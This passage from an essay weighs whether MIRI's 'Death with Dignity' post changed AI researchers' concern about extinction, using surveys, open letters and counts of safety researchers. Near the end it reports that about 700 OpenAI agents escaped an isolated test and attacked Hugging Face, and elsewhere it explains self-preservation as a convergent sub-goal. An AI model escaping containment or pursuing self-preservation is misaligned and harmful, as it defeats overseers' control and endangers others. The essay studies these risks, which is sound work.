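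These surveys could miss the people the Dignity post put off, since researchers who are tired of hearing about extinction may not want to answer questions about it. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 round after reading the questions. He complained that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

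Grace replied to this kind of criticism in an *FAQ* published by AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit partway through because they disliked the questions. She also found the same median, 5%, among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the subject.

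This is a good defence of the 5% figure against the charge that safety enthusiasts produced it. It is less helpful for measuring change, because the people who respond can differ between rounds. About 15% of the researchers Grace's team contacted took part in 2023, and about 10% in 2024. In the 2024 round, 2,052 people replied to 19,874 invitations, and the team then removed some people it had invited by mistake.

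In 2024, 51% of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. If the lost third of respondents all stayed away because they put the risk below 10%, adding them back would cut that share to 34%, and the apparent rise since 2023 would become a fall. This assumption is extreme, because most people who ignore surveys do so because they are busy. In Grace's own small, informal poll, only about a tenth of non-respondents had stayed away because of their opinions. Still, a growing group of researchers could have stopped engaging with the issue even though the average among those who reply is stable.

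The 2024 sample probably also has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues Grace's team recruits from.

### How close did researchers come to MIRI's view?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yudkowsky's estimate as above 95%. In the 2024 survey, about half of the researchers gave at least 10% and about a quarter gave at least 25%. These estimates were much lower than Yudkowsky's, even though the question covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, a broader outcome than the one he predicts. In log odds, the median estimate rose by about one bit between 2023 and 2024 and would have to rise by more than seven further bits to reach 95%.

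Even so, the median researcher is not a sceptic. Like Bengio's 20%, an estimate of 10% is closer in log odds to 99% than to LeCun's 0.01%, though only slightly.

Many researchers also think people's concerns about future AI risks come largely from misunderstanding AI research. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, about 55% said this was true "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". The question did not mention Yudkowsky, and respondents may have been thinking of the general public, but researchers with this opinion would be a hard audience for an outsider who claims near-certainty.

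Researchers who support safety research may not support the kind MIRI wants, either. Grace's definition of safety research includes making models easier to interpret, formally verifying AI systems, and policy work on spreading the benefits of AI. In 2023, one version of the definition also included reducing bias.

Grace and colleagues asked specifically about the alignment problem, which they described as the danger that an advanced AI will do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. Of the respondents, 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in AI. A majority also thought it harder than other problems, but respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today. Gates and Hobbhahn heard something similar in their conversations, where agreement rarely led people to change their work.

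#### Other surveys with other questions

Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a mid-2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, about 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Because the statement was only about plausibility, a researcher who put the probability at 2% and one who put it at 90% could both agree with it.

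Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% volunteered existential risk as their main concern. In Grace's 2024 survey, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. A researcher can worry much more about deepfakes and still believe there is a 10% chance of catastrophe.

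#### Unfamiliar ideas

Field found that the least concerned people in his 2025 survey were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. He asked how well respondents knew several concepts and counted those who had never heard of each one or had only heard of it:

| Concept | Meaning | All respondents | Academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Getting AI to pursue what its makers intend | 33% | 30% |
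| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI whose work people can't easily check | 58% | 63% |
| Instrumental convergence | Very different goals can lead to the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on | 63% | 70% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | What people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly | 77% | 80% |

Yudkowsky invented the last of these ideas, and instrumental convergence is central to his argument that an AI with almost any goal would be dangerous. Most of the academics barely knew either idea, so they are very unlikely to have rejected his reasoning after studying it, though they might have heard his conclusion and decided not to look into the argument for it.

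Field also found that opinions fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that somebody could always switch off a misbehaving system. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives such as self-preservation, and knew more AI safety terms.

He suggests that better explanations of the basic concepts would help. They might, but causation could run the other way, since people who aren't worried have little reason to read about AI safety. The few safety researchers among his respondents, most of them from a single fellowship programme, were both more concerned and better informed, so they alone could account for part of the correlation.

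### Letters, warnings and recruits

Researchers' actions are stronger evidence of their concern than survey answers. An open letter published in March 2023 called for AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Bengio and Stuart Russell. Yudkowsky didn't sign because he thought its demands didn't go far enough.

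In May 2023, hundreds of AI experts and other public figures signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included more than 100 professors of AI, along with Hinton, Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. So a year after the "Death with Dignity" post, talk of extinction was respectable enough for some of the best-known people in the field to endorse it publicly.

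The sentence contained no probability and proposed no policy, so someone who put the risk at 1% could sign it alongside someone who put it at 99%. Its success shows that many researchers would endorse a warning about extinction, and perhaps that they found this easier when they weren't asked to be certain.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed another open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Signing such a letter is riskier for an employee than for an outsider, though many people who work at AI companies do no research.

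The number of people working on alignment has also grown. In its early years, MIRI counted about five in the world. Stephen McAleese, who has tried to list technical AI safety researchers by organisation, estimated that there were about 300 in 2022 and about 600 in 2025, which is growth of about 26% a year.

These counts are rough and depend on who qualifies as a safety researcher. Machine learning as a whole grew quickly during those years, so safety's share of the field may have risen little or not at all. The totals also don't show how many newcomers were established machine learning researchers who changed direction. Many could have been students who chose alignment from the start, and a message that repelled established researchers might have had no effect on these students.

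### Warnings and surveys in autumn 2026

Researchers at the leading companies became much more outspoken in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of recklessly racing to build systems they couldn't fully control. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported his warning and Evan Hubinger's estimate that the risk of extinction is above 10%.

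Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, interviewed him and 11 other current and former employees of AI companies for a video series. Another interviewee, Geoffrey Irving, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech article on the series, also gives interviewees' reasons for staying at AI companies or leaving. Nanda said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the danger. Jeffrey Ladish, who had tried to make the "Death with Dignity" post less demoralising, had left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight.

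Nanda is a counterexample to the idea that people will work to prevent doom only if they think it is almost certain. But we can't tell from the interviews how common his attitude is. Palisade found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and members of safety teams were overrepresented, as Palisade acknowledged.

Newer surveys have mixed results. Between 1 and 9 October, the online publication Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. Nearly 40% thought companies should slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Yet almost half expected AI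 to be good for humanity in the long run. With 103 people, a result near 40% has a margin of error of more than nine percentage points even if the sample is random, so the survey can't establish that support for slowing down has grown since 2024.

A month later, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This may be the same survey, with the figures for slowing and stopping combined.

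*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), which compared AI practitioners with the public, found that only 33% of the practitioners had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact. In 2025, the Pew Research Center had found that 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The difference is weak evidence of a fall in optimism, because the two surveys questioned different kinds of people and asked somewhat different questions. An unfavourable view can also come from worries about misinformation, which was among the most pressing concerns in both surveys.

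### Other reasons for silence

A few months after the Dignity post, Bensinger tried to explain why so few machine learning researchers talked seriously about AGI. He thought that individual researchers changed their minds but seldom told their colleagues, because the subject sounded strange and they feared looking like cranks. Colleagues might also hear a warning as an attack on the whole field. Most scientists have no experience of holding back research because of what it might do decades later, so a worried researcher may feel alone and have no respectable role to take.

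Bensinger also noticed that researchers are tempted both to talk up what AI could become, so that their work sounds important, and to talk it down, so that they sound sober. He listed some ways to avoid this conflict: focusing on familiar goals such as curing cancer, placing any large effects in the indefinite future, or insisting that a scientist's job doesn't include thinking about the future.

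A commenter who had worked in the AI laboratory of a large technology company said that raising AGI safety over lunch was a faux pas there. Colleagues found it distracting, and rude because it implied that work they cared about was harmful. It also lowered a person's status. People associated the subject with the online forum where Yudkowsky and his colleagues wrote, and assumed that anyone who raised it had right-leaning views on diversity and cared more about science fiction than about disadvantaged people.

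In this commenter's experience, most engineers and scientists learned from the people around them which ethical problems were their responsibility, and seldom worked it out from first principles. Fairness had become part of the job this way. When a programmer trained a language model on hateful posts from the website 4chan and deployed it there, prominent researchers quickly organised a public letter of condemnation. The commenter thought alignment could become a shared responsibility the same way, though this might require political language that many alignment researchers dislike. Others objected that tying AI safety to one side of a political conflict would make it harder to pass laws, or that the larger cause would absorb AI safety.

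Another commenter blamed the AI winters, when funding collapsed after researchers promised far more than they could deliver. Those broken promises made grand predictions embarrassing, as happened with nuclear fusion. If predicting AGI isn't respectable, predicting that it will kill everyone is even less so. By 2022, people in industry could mention AGI more freely than academics.

Another possible explanation is that the existing arguments weren't very strong. One commenter thought so, and suspected that they seemed convincing mainly because the people who discussed them had already accepted them. The commenter wanted a case that started from present computer systems instead of thought experiments, much as the authors in Gates and Burns's study did.

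Nearly all of these barriers are older than the Dignity post, so they could explain most of the field's reluctance without it. But they aren't entirely separate from MIRI. Yudkowsky had been the best-known writer on that forum for years, and his post saying that everyone would die probably didn't make the forum look less eccentric to sceptical engineers.

Bensinger drew the opposite practical conclusion. He argued that if researchers keep quiet because they are unsure what they can safely say, somebody has to widen the range of acceptable opinion, and bluntness does this better than caution. In his example from 2014, Stephen Hawking's sober writing about the danger of AI did not get people talking, but discussion suddenly became widespread after Elon Musk said that building AGI was like "summoning the demon". However, Musk was rich, famous and admired in the technology industry, so other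 people could repeat his opinion at little risk to their reputations. Agreeing with Yudkowsky would have given a junior researcher much less protection.

### Would concern have grown faster without the post?

Even a large rise in concern after April 2022 wouldn't show that the Dignity post was harmless, because other events could have caused the rise. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and GPT-4 the following March, and Hinton and Bengio gave public warnings that carried far more weight among machine learning researchers than Yudkowsky's.

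In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face after escaping a supposedly isolated test. Two months later the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that AI development should slow. Any of these events could have alarmed many researchers who had never heard of MIRI.

To judge the post's effect, we would need to know what would have happened without it. Support for more safety research rose from 69% in 2022 to the 72% that Grace's team found in 2024. Without the post, it might have risen to 76%, reached the same 72%, or stayed at 69%. The survey results are consistent with all three possibilities, so they can't establish whether MIRI added to the growth in concern or slowed it down.

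The effect may also be too small to see in an average. If one machine learning researcher in ten read the post, and their estimates of the risk fell by five percentage points as a result, the mean for the whole field would drop by only half a point, much less than the uncertainty in the 2022 figures. Yet the field has tens of thousands of active authors, so thousands of people would have become less worried.

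Future surveys could provide somewhat better evidence by asking whether respondents know Yudkowsky's views, when they first heard them, and what they thought of AI risk at the time. Comparing those who know his views with those who don't would not be enough on its own, because people who were already curious about AI risk are more likely to have come across him. People's memories of what they believed years ago are also unreliable.

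It is too late to run the most useful survey, which would have questioned the same researchers shortly before and shortly after 1 April 2022. Gates came close by accident, interviewing researchers shortly before the post and sending follow-up emails a few months after it. But the follow-up was about the effects of the interview, and any researcher who had changed their mind by then might have been responding to the interview, the post, or something else they had read that spring.
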